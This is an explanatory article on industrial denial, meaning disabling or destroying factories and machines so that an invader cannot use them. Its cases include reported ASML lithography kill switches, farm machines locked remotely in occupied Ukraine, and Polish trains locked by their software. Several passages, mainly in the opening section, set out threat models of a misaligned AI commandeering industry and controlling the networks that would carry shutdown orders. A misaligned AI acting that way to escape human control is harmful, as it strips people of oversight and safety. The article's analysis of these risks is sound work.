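# Disabling or destroying critical manufacturing equipment to deny it to an invader or a misaligned AI

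## What it means to deny someone a factory

Industrial denial means making industry unusable to whoever takes it, by any method. Retreating armies have wrecked their own side's factories and oil wells so that an advancing enemy could not use them, a policy historians call scorched earth. Some modern machines also depend on their makers for software, parts and engineers, which gives people far from the factory a way to stop it. A newer question is whether humans who were losing control to a misaligned AI could leave it no industry it could use. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would oppose.

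Losing factories would matter to an AI because it runs on hardware that wears out. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that AI systems without human help would have to repair and eventually replace their chips, the buildings that house them and the power supply. They could grow for a while by making their code more efficient. After that they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers and build power plants. Cotra calls systems that can do all this without human labour "self-sufficient AI", and says an AI that killed everyone before reaching that stage would also be destroying itself. She gives no failure rate for chips, so an AI cut off from new ones might last a short time or many years.

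A misaligned AI that needs industrial capacity could get it more easily by commandeering, which means taking over existing factories, machines and workers. The harder route is scratch bootstrapping, which means rebuilding an industrial base from a small set of tools and raw or salvaged materials. Denial is an attempt to prevent commandeering. It will rarely succeed completely, and most of the interesting cases lie between a plant that runs the day after capture and one reduced to scrap.

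Workers belong in that definition because today's chip industry cannot run without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how many people it takes to keep today's AI systems running, including workers in mines, power stations and logistics as well as chip plants. Cotra guesses tens of millions, but says she would rather have a detailed map of who does what. The number matters for commandeering because an AI that needs tens of millions of cooperative people has a much harder task than one that could get by with a few thousand it had bribed or coerced.

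### Fabs and the machines inside them

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. For each layer of the chip, machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases then etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Some layers are also bombarded with ions to adjust their electrical properties. Then the remaining coating comes off and the next layer begins. Because the layers pass through the same kinds of machine repeatedly, a fab that loses every machine of one essential kind stops producing chips, even if the rest of the building is undamaged.

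Discussions of denial most often mention the lithography machine. ASML, the dominant Dutch manufacturer, describes it as essentially a projector. Light passes through a blueprint four times larger than the intended pattern, and the machine's optics shrink the image onto the wafer. The wafer then shifts slightly and the machine prints another copy. Making a complete chip requires repeating this process 100 or more times.

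The two families of lithography machine differ in the wavelength of light they use, and shorter wavelengths print smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses lasers with wavelengths of 248 or 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, which no ordinary lamp or laser supplies, so the machine has to make it. As ASML's *Light and lasers* explains, one laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of molten tin and a stronger pulse vaporises it into a glowing plasma, 50,000 times a second.

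Chipmakers use EUV machines to print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, but DUV machines still print most of the layers. Losing either type would therefore stop production at an advanced fab.

ASML is the only company in the world that makes EUV machines. Its two main competitors in DUV are Canon and Nikon of Japan. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German firm, Carl Zeiss SMT, and tells its investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not deliver for a long period. About 900 other companies supply parts for its products. ASML has produced only 340 EUV systems, 26 of which have been decommissioned, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Someone who captured a fab with inoperable EUV machines could get new ones only if ASML and its suppliers were still working and willing to sell.

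Having a machine also would not enable a captor to build more. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that taking one apart could help engineers learn about its components faster but would not give them experience in integrating and maintaining the whole machine. They also mention press reports from December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory, with help from former ASML engineers, had built an EUV prototype by studying older machines. A prototype is still far from a production line, but it suggests that ASML's monopoly could eventually end with enough time and effort.

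### Four methods of denial

*Remote disablement* means stopping a machine from a distance, either by sending a command or by withholding an authorisation that the machine needs. A command requires a working connection, so a captor can defeat it by cutting the cable first. But if the machine needs an authorisation that the maker must renew, cutting the cable makes the authorisation lapse. The press tends to call both methods a "kill switch", a term that doesn't specify whether the machine can be restarted.

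In 2026 ASML told American officials that it can automatically detect an interruption, abnormal behaviour or a lost connection anywhere in its EUV fleet, according to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. ASML was rebutting a suspicion that it had lost track of a machine, so it had good reason to stress its oversight. Being able to detect that a machine has gone offline also doesn't mean ASML can stop it, although press reports have said ASML can stop its machines in Taiwan.

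*Service denial* means withdrawing the maker's engineers, spare parts and software so that a machine degrades or stops. Chipmakers depend heavily on this support. ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff and earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2025, a quarter of its total sales. Governments can also cut off this support, and American rules already limit the support that US persons may give to advanced fabs in China.

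It is much harder to say how fast an unserviced machine would fail, and the evidence from ASML is mixed. About 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other firms to do it. But old machines need upkeep to last. Keeping ASML's machines from the early 1990s running has taken a programme of about ten years, in which its engineers redesigned obsolete electronics and recovered lost documentation.

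*Sabotage* is deliberate and usually covert damage by an insider or an attacker. Its effect depends more on how long replacement takes than on the size of the damage, and highly specialised equipment with a single supplier may take a long time to replace. *Demolition* is the open destruction of a plant, normally by its owner or the owner's government. It is the most thorough method and the most demanding, because people have to prepare it, stay until the last moment and still be willing to destroy the plant.

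| Method | Speed | Reversibility | Who holds the trigger | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disablement | Minutes for a command; longer if an authorisation has to lapse | High, for the maker and for anyone who finds a way round the lock | The maker, or whoever controls the maker's systems | The whole plant, physically intact |
| Service denial | Gradual; depends on wear and on the stock of spare parts | High at first, lower as machines degrade | The maker, its suppliers and their governments | A plant that runs less and less well |
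| Sabotage | Quick once someone has access | Varies with the part and its supplier | An insider or an attacker | Everything outside the damaged equipment |
| Demolition | Hours or days, after preparation | Low; the taker must rebuild | Owners, troops or officials on the spot | The site, scrap, and similar plants elsewhere |

People will be readier to order a shutdown on incomplete evidence if they can undo it, since a false alarm would then mean only some lost production. Demolishing a fab on a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But a captor may learn to restart a plant that its owner can restart, so the methods people are most likely to use in time are also the ones that leave the captor the most usable equipment.

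All four methods act mainly on equipment, but a factory also depends on what its workers know. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, asks in his conversation with Cotra what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished while the machines and textbooks stayed. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the skill is knowing which setting stops which fault on which machine. If so, losing the staff would deny someone a fab more effectively than most damage to the machines would. Lee says, though, that he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. Cotra replies that AI systems might already have learned much of this in training, since automating such work would be profitable, or might work it out by trial and error. If she is right, an intact but deserted fab would be much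 more useful to an AI.

### Measuring success

The simplest measure is the share of a plant's or an industry's capacity that is lost. This means little without the recovery time, which runs from disablement until output returns to a stated share of its earlier level. The choice of share matters because a plant may regain half its output within weeks but take years to regain the rest.

The drop in output and the time repairs take together give a rough total of the production denied. If damage cuts a plant's output by 60% and repairs restore it at a steady rate over ten months, the average loss over the period is 30%, so whoever seizes the plant loses about three months of normal production. A complete stoppage of three months denies the same amount. However, an occupier who needs something from the plant next week could still get some output from the damaged plant, but none from the stopped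 one.

If a stoppage at a fab ruins the wafers in progress, the first finished chips may come out as much as six months after the machines restart, because a wafer can take that long to process. A source that reports only when the equipment was repaired, and not when output recovered, will therefore understate how long the denial lasted.

The remaining measure, and the easiest to forget, is substitution, since a taker who loses one machine may do the job with another. China has had no legal access to EUV machines, yet its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced seven-nanometre-class chips on DUV machines by printing several patterns one after another on the same wafer. Gilli and colleagues call the technique inefficient, hard to scale and prone to defects, and they see no current alternative to ASML's machines at five nanometres and below. Withholding EUV therefore reduced the quality and volume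 of China's leading-edge chips but left the country with a working chip industry.

An AI might have more room to substitute than a state does. It could run on existing chips, and fit more copies of itself on them through the software improvements that Cotra describes. For some purposes it might also have little need of the newest fabs, because sensors and the other simple chips that robots and power equipment use in large numbers are made with older types of machine. Thousands of ASML systems are in service worldwide, of which only a few hundred are EUV machines. Disabling every EUV machine would severely reduce the supply of advanced AI processors but leave most of the older capacity intact.

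### Threats, and what there is to go on

An owner can try to deter an invader by announcing that a factory will be worthless after capture. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an attack by threatening losses rather than by making the attack fail. It depends on the invader knowing about the threat, believing it and wanting the factory in the first place. Denial that is only meant to limit loss requires none of these conditions. It leaves whoever takes the factory with less when deterrence has failed or was never an option, and it can stay secret until it is carried out.

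Denial and deterrence conflict over secrecy. Announcing a plan to disable a factory gives an attacker time to stockpile parts, recruit engineers, or seize the people able to trigger it. A secret plan avoids this but deters nobody. The conflict may be sharper with a misaligned AI, because the threat would have to be public enough for the AI to take it seriously, yet rely on a mechanism the AI could not disarm beforehand. It is unknown whether an AI would respond to such a threat, though one that still depended on human industry would have a reason to.

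The evidence is uneven. Sabotage cases and wartime demolitions are the most useful, because equipment was actually damaged and there is often a record of when production resumed. Machines that manufacturers have locked or stopped servicing show that remote methods can work, though mostly on equipment far simpler than a lithography scanner. Archives contain plans that officials refused, delayed or never used, which are better evidence of willingness to act than of the effect of acting. There are press reports and company statements about chipmaking machines, and a long strategic debate about demolishing Taiwan's fabs, which has not happened. Crisis exercises and expert forecasts are the closest in subject to the AI question, but they record what people do in a simulation or expect to happen.

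Nobody has ever tried to deny industry to an AI, so any conclusions about that case rest on analogy with past wars. Denial might work better against an AI than it did against armies. An army that captured a wrecked oilfield had its own engineers and a functioning economy behind it, and an AI facing denial on a world scale might have neither. Denial might also work worse, because the army arrived from outside after the damage was done, while a misaligned AI might have been helping to run the plant for years and might control the network that would carry a shutdown order.

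## Reports that lithography machines can be shut off remotely

The belief that ASML can shut off its machines in Taiwan remotely rests almost entirely on one news article. On 21 May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), ASML's biggest customer for EUV machines, had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking equipment if China invaded Taiwan. TechCentral, a South African technology site, republished the article in full. Other outlets retold the story within days, and several changed what it said.

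### What Bloomberg published

Bloomberg attributed the story to anonymous "people familiar with the matter" and did not disclose whether they worked for a company or a government. Two of them said that American officials had privately raised the prospect of a Chinese attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that the Dutch government had met with ASML about the threat, and that the company had reassured officials it could disable the machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to better assess the risks.

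According to the sources' brief description, an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and as part of that ASML can remotely force a shutoff that would act as a kill switch. It isn't clear whether ASML could send a stop instruction at any time through the channel it uses for updates, or would have to wait until a machine is due for maintenance. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) describes a software update applied during maintenance, which supports the second reading. If that is right, the shutoff might come too late, since an invasion could begin between service sessions.

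Bloomberg's article opens by saying that both ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines, but it never describes TSMC's. It does say that some customers, including TSMC, have joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their own machines' systems. TSMC's engineers could presumably stop a machine from inside the fab without help from the Netherlands. This would not depend on outside communications, but it would require people in the building who were willing and able to act.

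ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the American defence and commerce departments did not reply. When The Register asked ASML about a kill switch, the company again declined to discuss it and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

Bloomberg's four sources make it likely that the Dutch government asked and that ASML gave the assurance, but they are much weaker evidence that the assurance was accurate. They may have known only what ASML told officials, and ASML had reason to sound confident because it needs the Dutch government's permission to export its best machines. The sources may also have wanted China to read the story. Jared McKinney, a scholar at the US Air War College who had earlier proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs, thinks the Taiwanese authorities and ASML were publicising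 the capability. If he is right, they had a motive to exaggerate its reliability.

ASML's refusal to comment is only weak evidence that the story is true. The company has flatly denied other stories that it considered false, but it had reasons to neither deny nor confirm this one. A denial would have undermined what it had reportedly just told its own government, and a confirmation might have alarmed customers who pay more than €200 million for a machine, so declining to comment was the easiest course whether or not the shutoff existed.

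### What other outlets added

Much of what people believe about the kill switch comes from retellings of Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg reported only that the companies could disable the machines, but the edited version in Bangkok Post opens by saying that plans are in place to do so. Capital Brief headlined its article *ASML and TMSC will remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan*, although the text reported only that they could. heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* changed the government that received ASML's assurance to the American one.

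The most misleading addition was the idea that the machines would destroy themselves. Tom's Hardware's headline was *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*, and Law (2024) used the same term in *TSMC Has Kill Switches Built Into Its EUV Machines*. Bloomberg wrote that the machines could be disabled or shut off, and nothing in its article suggests physical damage. Tom's Hardware also said that the companies had added the feature to calm American fears. Bloomberg reported both the fears and the capability, but did not say that the fears had led to the capability or when ASML had acquired it. The capability may be a by-product of how ASML maintains its machines.

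The difference matters because a captor who bypassed a software lock would have a working EUV machine, and one who failed could still take it apart. Richard Gordon, a former semiconductor analyst at the research firm Gartner, told The Register that a kill switch would not prevent reverse engineering, and that this is why people also talk about booby traps. He offered no evidence that anyone had installed a booby trap.

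McKinney (2024) overstates Bloomberg's report in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, citing it for the claim that the Dutch government "has exercised using" the kill switch. Bloomberg's sources described only simulations of a possible invasion. Those could have been desk exercises about trade and supply in which nobody practised a shutoff or considered how one would work.

Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, seemed to confirm the story two days after it appeared, when a lawmaker asked him about it. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) quotes him as saying that "it can be done" with today's smart manufacturing technology. He reasoned that any machine in any industry can be controlled remotely, and therefore stopped, if it is online. Wu had only just taken office, and he did not claim to know of any function that ASML had built.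 His answer shows that he found the report plausible. The main difficulty is that an invader could disconnect the machines.

### Whether a seized fab could run anyway

Bloomberg ended its 2024 article by citing Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force because an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg took this as a hint that invaders would find the machines out of order. According to The Register, which dates the interview to 2022, Liu's reason was that TSMC's plants depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. On that account, an invasion would stop the plants by cutting them off from their foreign suppliers. This is service denial, and it would happen with or without a kill switch.

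Taiwanese officials have made the same argument. Tom's Hardware quotes Chen Ming-tong, then head of the island's National Security Bureau, as saying that TSMC could not continue production without key components or equipment such as ASML's. Andrew Buss of the market research firm IDC told The Register that the machines would probably not last long without their makers' support. Gordon agreed that they would be hard to run for long and asked why anyone would then bother to disable them.

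One answer is that "not long" could be long enough to help the captor. None of these people gave a figure, and Bloomberg's sources said only that the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts. A fab with some spare parts and engineers who already do part of the maintenance might keep producing for weeks or months. An immediate shutoff would deny the captor that output. It would also prevent the captor's engineers from studying the machines while they were running properly, which is probably the best time to learn how to keep them running.

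Liu and Chen also had a stake in what they said. Both wanted Beijing to believe that it could not gain TSMC by invading, and Liu, as TSMC's chairman, had good reason to discourage the idea of destroying its factories. They may still be right, but McKinney expects that Chinese engineers would in time find a good enough solution, as they did with DUV machines. If so, dependence on foreign support would only delay the captor, and nobody has published an estimate of that delay based on more than general knowledge of the industry.

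### The 2026 dispute over a machine in China

ASML disclosed more about its control over the machines two years later. In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, met ASML's leaders, and in a series of meetings he raised the concern that one of its EUV machines had reached China in breach of export controls. ASML then circulated a document in Washington headed "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China*, the company counted 314 machines in operation, besides the 26 decommissioned ones, and said none of them were in China. It said that it detects lost connections automatically and that customers could not move a machine without ASML because the machines require special handling. The Economist reported that ASML also told American officials it knew the exact location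 of every machine.

Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China specialised equipment for transporting EUV machines and components that could be used in them, but they refused to show it or to say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine there. ASML denied all of it. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) summarises an emailed statement to Reuters in which the company also noted that its most advanced systems weigh 180 tons, which would make them hard to smuggle. People briefed on the American claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" but "not unfounded".

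The Dutch government gave ASML some support but did not vouch for it. A civil servant's note of 3 July, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes Bloomberg's story as a report of rumours. A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that there was currently no reason for enforcement action, but refused to assess ASML's statements in public or to discuss the government's contacts with individual companies. Outsiders therefore can't expect the ministry to confirm or correct the 2024 report about its meeting with ASML. By October the argument had largely shifted to a proposed American ban on selling and servicing DUV machines in China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

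ASML's claims are fairly good evidence about smuggling. Someone would have to disconnect a machine to move it, and ASML would notice that it had stopped sending data and could ask the customer why. The evidence is weaker for the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably send no data, so ASML must rely on records and inspections to know where they are. Monitoring complete machines also can't detect spare parts that reach China by another route.

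The same abilities would be much less useful in an invasion. An invader who captured a TSMC fab would have the machines already installed and would not need to move them. ASML would lose contact with a large part of its fleet at about the same time, but it could not tell from that alone whether a cable had broken, the power had failed or soldiers were in the building, and it could not send anyone to check.

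Monitoring only requires the fab to send data to the Netherlands. To disable a machine, ASML would have to send an instruction back, and the machine would have to carry it out even when the people on site want to keep it running. A company could build monitoring without remote shutdown, and many customers would prefer that. Jacobs wrote that ASML can track every EUV system "in real time", which goes a little beyond the wording of the document, but even perfect tracking would only show ASML which machines it had lost and would not let it disable them.

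ASML's regular remote software updates, which Gordon mentioned to The Register, are better evidence than the monitoring because they show that instructions reach the machines from outside. They don't show whether a machine would accept an unscheduled instruction that its owner had not approved, or how hard it would be for the owner to undo it.

### A command or an authorisation

Cutting a machine's network cable prevents a remote shutdown command from reaching it. But if the machine needs regularly renewed authorisation to run, cutting the cable makes it stop when the current authorisation expires. The two designs also differ in who has to act during an attack and in what could go wrong in peacetime.

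Someone has to decide to send a shutdown command while the connection still works. The command would be fast, since a single decision could stop every machine in Taiwan within minutes. However, anyone who stole the means to issue it could do the same in peacetime. This would be extremely damaging, since TSMC makes 99% of the world's AI accelerators (the specialised processors that train and run AI models), according to a TSMC senior vice-president quoted by Bloomberg in 2024.

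If a lithography machine needs an authorisation that its maker has to renew at intervals, it stops working when the authorisation expires. Nobody has to order a shutdown during the attack, and an invader who cuts the connection also blocks the renewal, so the machine runs only until the current authorisation ends.

How long a captor could then use the machine depends on how long each authorisation lasts and when the maker renews it. Suppose, for illustration, that an authorisation lasts 30 days and the maker renews it only on the day it expires. If the connection fails at a random moment, the average machine has 15 days left, and machines with different renewal dates would stop at different times over the month. If the maker instead renews the full 30 days every night, nearly all the machines would run for about 30 days and then stop together.

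With thirty days of authorised running, a captor could finish some wafers that were already well advanced but could hardly take new ones from start to finish, because wafers spend months in processing. A longer authorisation would let the captor finish more wafers. If the authorisation lasted only a day, an earthquake or a ship's anchor that cut Taiwan's connections could halt most of the world's production of advanced chips in peacetime, so TSMC would have good reason to refuse to buy machines on those terms.

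An authorisation requirement also fails if the captor controls whoever issues the authorisations. An army that held only the fab could not renew them, but someone who had taken over ASML's systems could renew them indefinitely.

The little public evidence suggests that the shutoff is triggered by a command rather than by a loss of contact. Bloomberg's sources spoke of ASML forcing a shutoff, and Wu spoke of controlling machines remotely. If every EUV machine stopped after a few weeks without contact, a smuggled one could not have stayed in use for long, and ASML would have had a very strong reply to Lutnick in 2026. The passages that Bloomberg quoted from ASML's document contain no such claim. The omission is weak evidence, because ASML may have kept the feature out of a paper that was bound to leak, or may have told officials about it privately.

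A lithography machine's need for spare parts and maintenance resembles an authorisation that each service visit renews for a while. If the visits end, the machine eventually stops without anyone deciding to shut it down. Unlike a digital authorisation, this one has no fixed expiry date, and a captor can delay the stoppage by hoarding parts or running fewer machines.

If the machines are shut off by a remote command, the weak point is the connection to Taiwan. According to McKinney, fifteen fibre-optic cables connect the island to the internet. Chinese vessels have already cut, supposedly by accident, the two cables that serve Matsu, a group of small islands that Taiwan governs. McKinney thinks ASML would struggle to get the command to the machines if China cut the main cables before an invasion and also used cyber attacks and jamming.

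Satellites could carry it instead, but in December 2024 McKinney considered the service Taiwan was acquiring, from Eutelsat's OneWeb, inadequate for this purpose. OneWeb's satellites cannot pass messages to one another, so each has to relay traffic directly between the user and a ground station, which makes the link easier to jam. He urged Taiwan to get access soon to SpaceX's Starlink or Amazon's Kuiper, which do have links between satellites. Taiwan's options may have improved since then.

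A stop command might be short enough for even a poor satellite link to carry, but a full software update would need much more capacity. Either way, TSMC would have to connect the link to the machines inside the fab's network in advance.

McKinney's worry assumes that ASML would wait until the invasion had started. ASML could shut the machines off earlier, when an attack looked likely but the cables were still intact. It would then risk stopping the world's most valuable factories on a false alarm, and the stoppage could add to the panic.

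### What nobody has disclosed

The main question that public reporting leaves open is whether people on site could reverse a shutoff. ASML would want to be able to undo a mistaken shutoff, so there must be some way to restart the machines unless the shutoff damages them. Restarting them may require something that only ASML holds in the Netherlands. But TSMC's engineers already have access to their own machines' systems, and a captor might be able to force them to use it. Nobody has reported whether that access extends to the functions that a shutoff would lock. It is therefore unclear how long a shutoff would keep the machines out of use, which could be anywhere from an afternoon to permanently.

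Bloomberg's sources described a shutoff only for EUV machines. No public source shows that ASML can do the same to its DUV machines, or that the makers of etching, deposition and inspection equipment can stop theirs. Wu's argument would cover every online machine, but he was describing what is technically possible. If only the EUV machines stopped, TSMC's most advanced production would stop, but its older lines could keep making the kind of chips used in cars, weapons and industrial equipment.

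No one has said who may give the order to shut the machines down. ASML runs the update system, the Dutch government licenses the exports, TSMC owns the machines, and American officials pressed for an answer. Buss told The Register that he would not be surprised if a kill switch were a condition of ASML's exports, but he was guessing. McKinney thinks that the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. It could also make the threat slower to carry out. If ASML needed approval from The Hague, and The Hague wanted to consult Taipei and Washington first, the cables needed to send the command might be cut before they agreed. If the machines instead ran on an authorisation that expired, they would stop unless somebody renewed it, so the same disagreement would shut them down.

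It is also unknown whether ASML has ever tried the shutoff on a production machine. TSMC would lose output during such a test and might have trouble restoring the machine's earlier performance, so both companies might avoid one. ASML could test a machine in its own factory at lower cost, which would show whether the command works but not whether a fab's experienced engineers, with time and a strong motive, could get the machine running again.

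## Machines locked from afar or cut off from their makers

Outsiders can't test how long a locked lithography machine would stay locked, but they can look at what happened to other equipment. Farm machines that Russian soldiers had stolen in Ukraine were locked remotely. Polish trains would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. Some metalworking machines stop working when they are moved. Two Chinese chipmakers lost the support of their American suppliers' engineers. The equipment stayed intact in all these cases, so whoever held it could keep looking for a way to run it.

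### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022, and over several weeks soldiers emptied Agrotek's John Deere dealership. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Some went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya. There the thieves could not turn on the combine harvesters, because someone had locked them remotely.

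CNN heard this from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but a second manufacturer gave the account some support. The Swedish firm Väderstad, whose equipment was also stolen, said that the machines had been remotely locked, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). It is less clear who sent the command. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealer, while The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) notes that the reports don't identify who did it. If a local dealer could lock the machines, nobody had to wait for head office to decide. It would also mean that many more people could lock a Deere machine than if only the manufacturer could.

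Whether the machines stayed locked is unknown. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that they could in any case sell the harvesters for parts. DW reported that some experts thought the software could be hacked. It also reported that American farmers had been using pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get round the company's restrictions on repair, so ways of defeating at least some of Deere's controls existed before the war. The lock may still have lasted long enough to matter, because a thief who steals a harvester in spring and can't start it until autumn misses the harvest.

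The stolen harvesters were easy to lock remotely because the thieves hadn't thought to remove their data connection, and the machines were still reporting their position from Chechnya. An army that seized a fab after years of headlines about a kill switch would probably be more careful to cut such connections.

### Trains that would not start

The best-documented workaround comes from a peacetime case in Poland. In 2022 a regional operator, the Lower Silesian Railway, began sending its eleven Impuls trains for the overhaul they need after a million kilometres. The trains' manufacturer, Newag, bid for the work, but an independent workshop called SPS won it with an offer of about $5.5 million, some $750,000 below Newag's. SPS reassembled the first train according to Newag's 20,000-page manual. The onboard computer showed that the train was ready to run, but no power reached the motors, and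 the same thing happened with the second train. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), the operator eventually had its six longest trains out of service and had to cut its timetable.

SPS's mechanics and electricians could not find the fault, so someone at the company searched the internet for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions. The team copied the memory of computers from working and stranded trains and compared the copies until they found stored values that differed. The analysis took two months, according to RollingStock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. The team got a train moving less than an hour before the operator's representatives arrived, days after the operator had decided to end the contract. They then wrote a tool that unlocked trains for other operators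 too.

Dragon Sector examined the software of 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. Some trains stopped working after standing for at least ten days in certain workshops, nearly all of which belonged to Newag's competitors. Others locked after a mechanic replaced a particular component, after a million kilometres, or on a certain date. No one had to send a command to trigger these locks, so cutting the trains' connections would not have prevented them.

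The trains stopped and outsiders restarted them, but the dispute over who wrote the locks is still in court. Newag denies that it put any locks in its trains and has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. It also says that an independent audit it commissioned found no such mechanisms, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. But Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that Poland's national computer emergency team considered the hackers' conclusions trustworthy, and Newag itself states in its lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, and that Poland's competition office has opened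 an inquiry.

They nearly failed. One of their two spare computers stopped responding when they loaded an older version of the software onto it, and the other later burned out. On the final night, they had to build one usable computer from the two broken ones. With slightly worse luck, the analysis would have taken much longer, and SPS would have lost the contract before the analysis was finished.

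BadCyber says that Dragon Sector's tool could repair all the trains, but Woźniak names one whose lock the team left in place. That lock depended on the date and was part of the program itself, so the team could not remove it by changing a stored setting. A changed program would have needed full recertification before the train could legally carry passengers. The train therefore still locked itself from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. The law helps protect such locks in peacetime, but an occupying army would hardly wait for certification. It also would not care about a lawsuit, or about Newag's demand that operators take the unlocked trains out of service, which 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports.

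Newag also got some trains running again, for an additional payment. A sequence of button presses in the driver's cab could unlock some trains, which was simpler than the method Dragon Sector used first. After the press reported that SPS had a train running, those trains received a software update that removed this option. A manufacturer that can still update a machine can close a workaround after someone finds it. It loses that ability when a captor cuts the connection, so a captor who has worked out how to unlock one machine can probably unlock the rest of the same model.

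### Machine tools that detect being moved

Arms factories depend on computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts to tolerances of thousandths of a millimetre. Some of these tools lock themselves when moved. Moody's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a milling machine from the Japanese firm Mori Seiki that shuts down if its sensors detect that someone has moved it, and won't restart until the manufacturer issues a code. The account comes from an owner's post on a machinists' forum. The lock seems to have been meant to satisfy an American requirement that such machines not end up in Iran.

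This method requires authorisation for the machine to run, rather than a command to shut it down, so a thief can't defeat it by unplugging the network. It also suits export control well, because a smuggler has to move the machine. It would not stop an invader who captured the whole factory and used the tools where they stood.

DMG MORI, the German-Japanese group that now includes Mori Seiki, says it is fitting more devices against unauthorised relocation. It also says it stopped all production at its factory in Ulyanovsk after the invasion of Ukraine to keep its technology from the Russian government. All but three of the employees moved to a transfer company. Documents obtained by journalists cast doubt on the company's account of its withdrawal, according to Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024). The Russian state had seized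 the plant by June 2024, and the plant was producing again that year, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). Mothballing the factory intact therefore kept it from the Russian state for about two years, though for much of that time the state had not yet tried to take it. It is unclear how the plant's output compares with earlier levels.

Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 other Western tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, StateWatch reports, and about 80% had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion. Machines already in place in 2022 would never have triggered a relocation lock. They could have suffered from a lack of spare parts and service, but it is hard to tell how much, since a tool in a factory may not be running.

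Russia has also kept importing machine tools. IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) found customs records of at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth of computer-controlled machines and components in 2023. StateWatch's *Lost machines Japanese Tsugami lathes forge weapons massively reaching Russian defense plants* reports that Japanese officials discovered more than 300 Tsugami lathes had disappeared after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 have turned up in Russia. Russia imported over $62 million worth of Tsugami lathes and components in 2024. Tools with German and Japanese control systems were still appearing in the country in 2025 and 2026, according to ZN.UA's *Machine tools for Iskanders*.

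None of this proves that Russian engineers have broken relocation locks. A smuggled lathe may never have had one, or a dealer may have obtained the code by giving a false address. But Russia did not need to break the locks if it could buy machines without them, or buy from makers who checked buyers less carefully. Locks on individual tools are of limited use when the holder can still trade with the rest of the world.

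### Fujian Jinhua and YMTC

Two Chinese makers of memory chips lost American support four years apart, with very different results. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company preparing to start production, on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Engineers from Jinhua's American equipment suppliers left, and UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing its production process, suspended the work, so production stalled before it had properly begun.

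Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, lost its suppliers' engineers in October 2022, when new American rules restricted the help that US persons could give to advanced Chinese fabs. Two months later, the US added YMTC to the Entity List. The company still kept making chips and later brought out newer generations.

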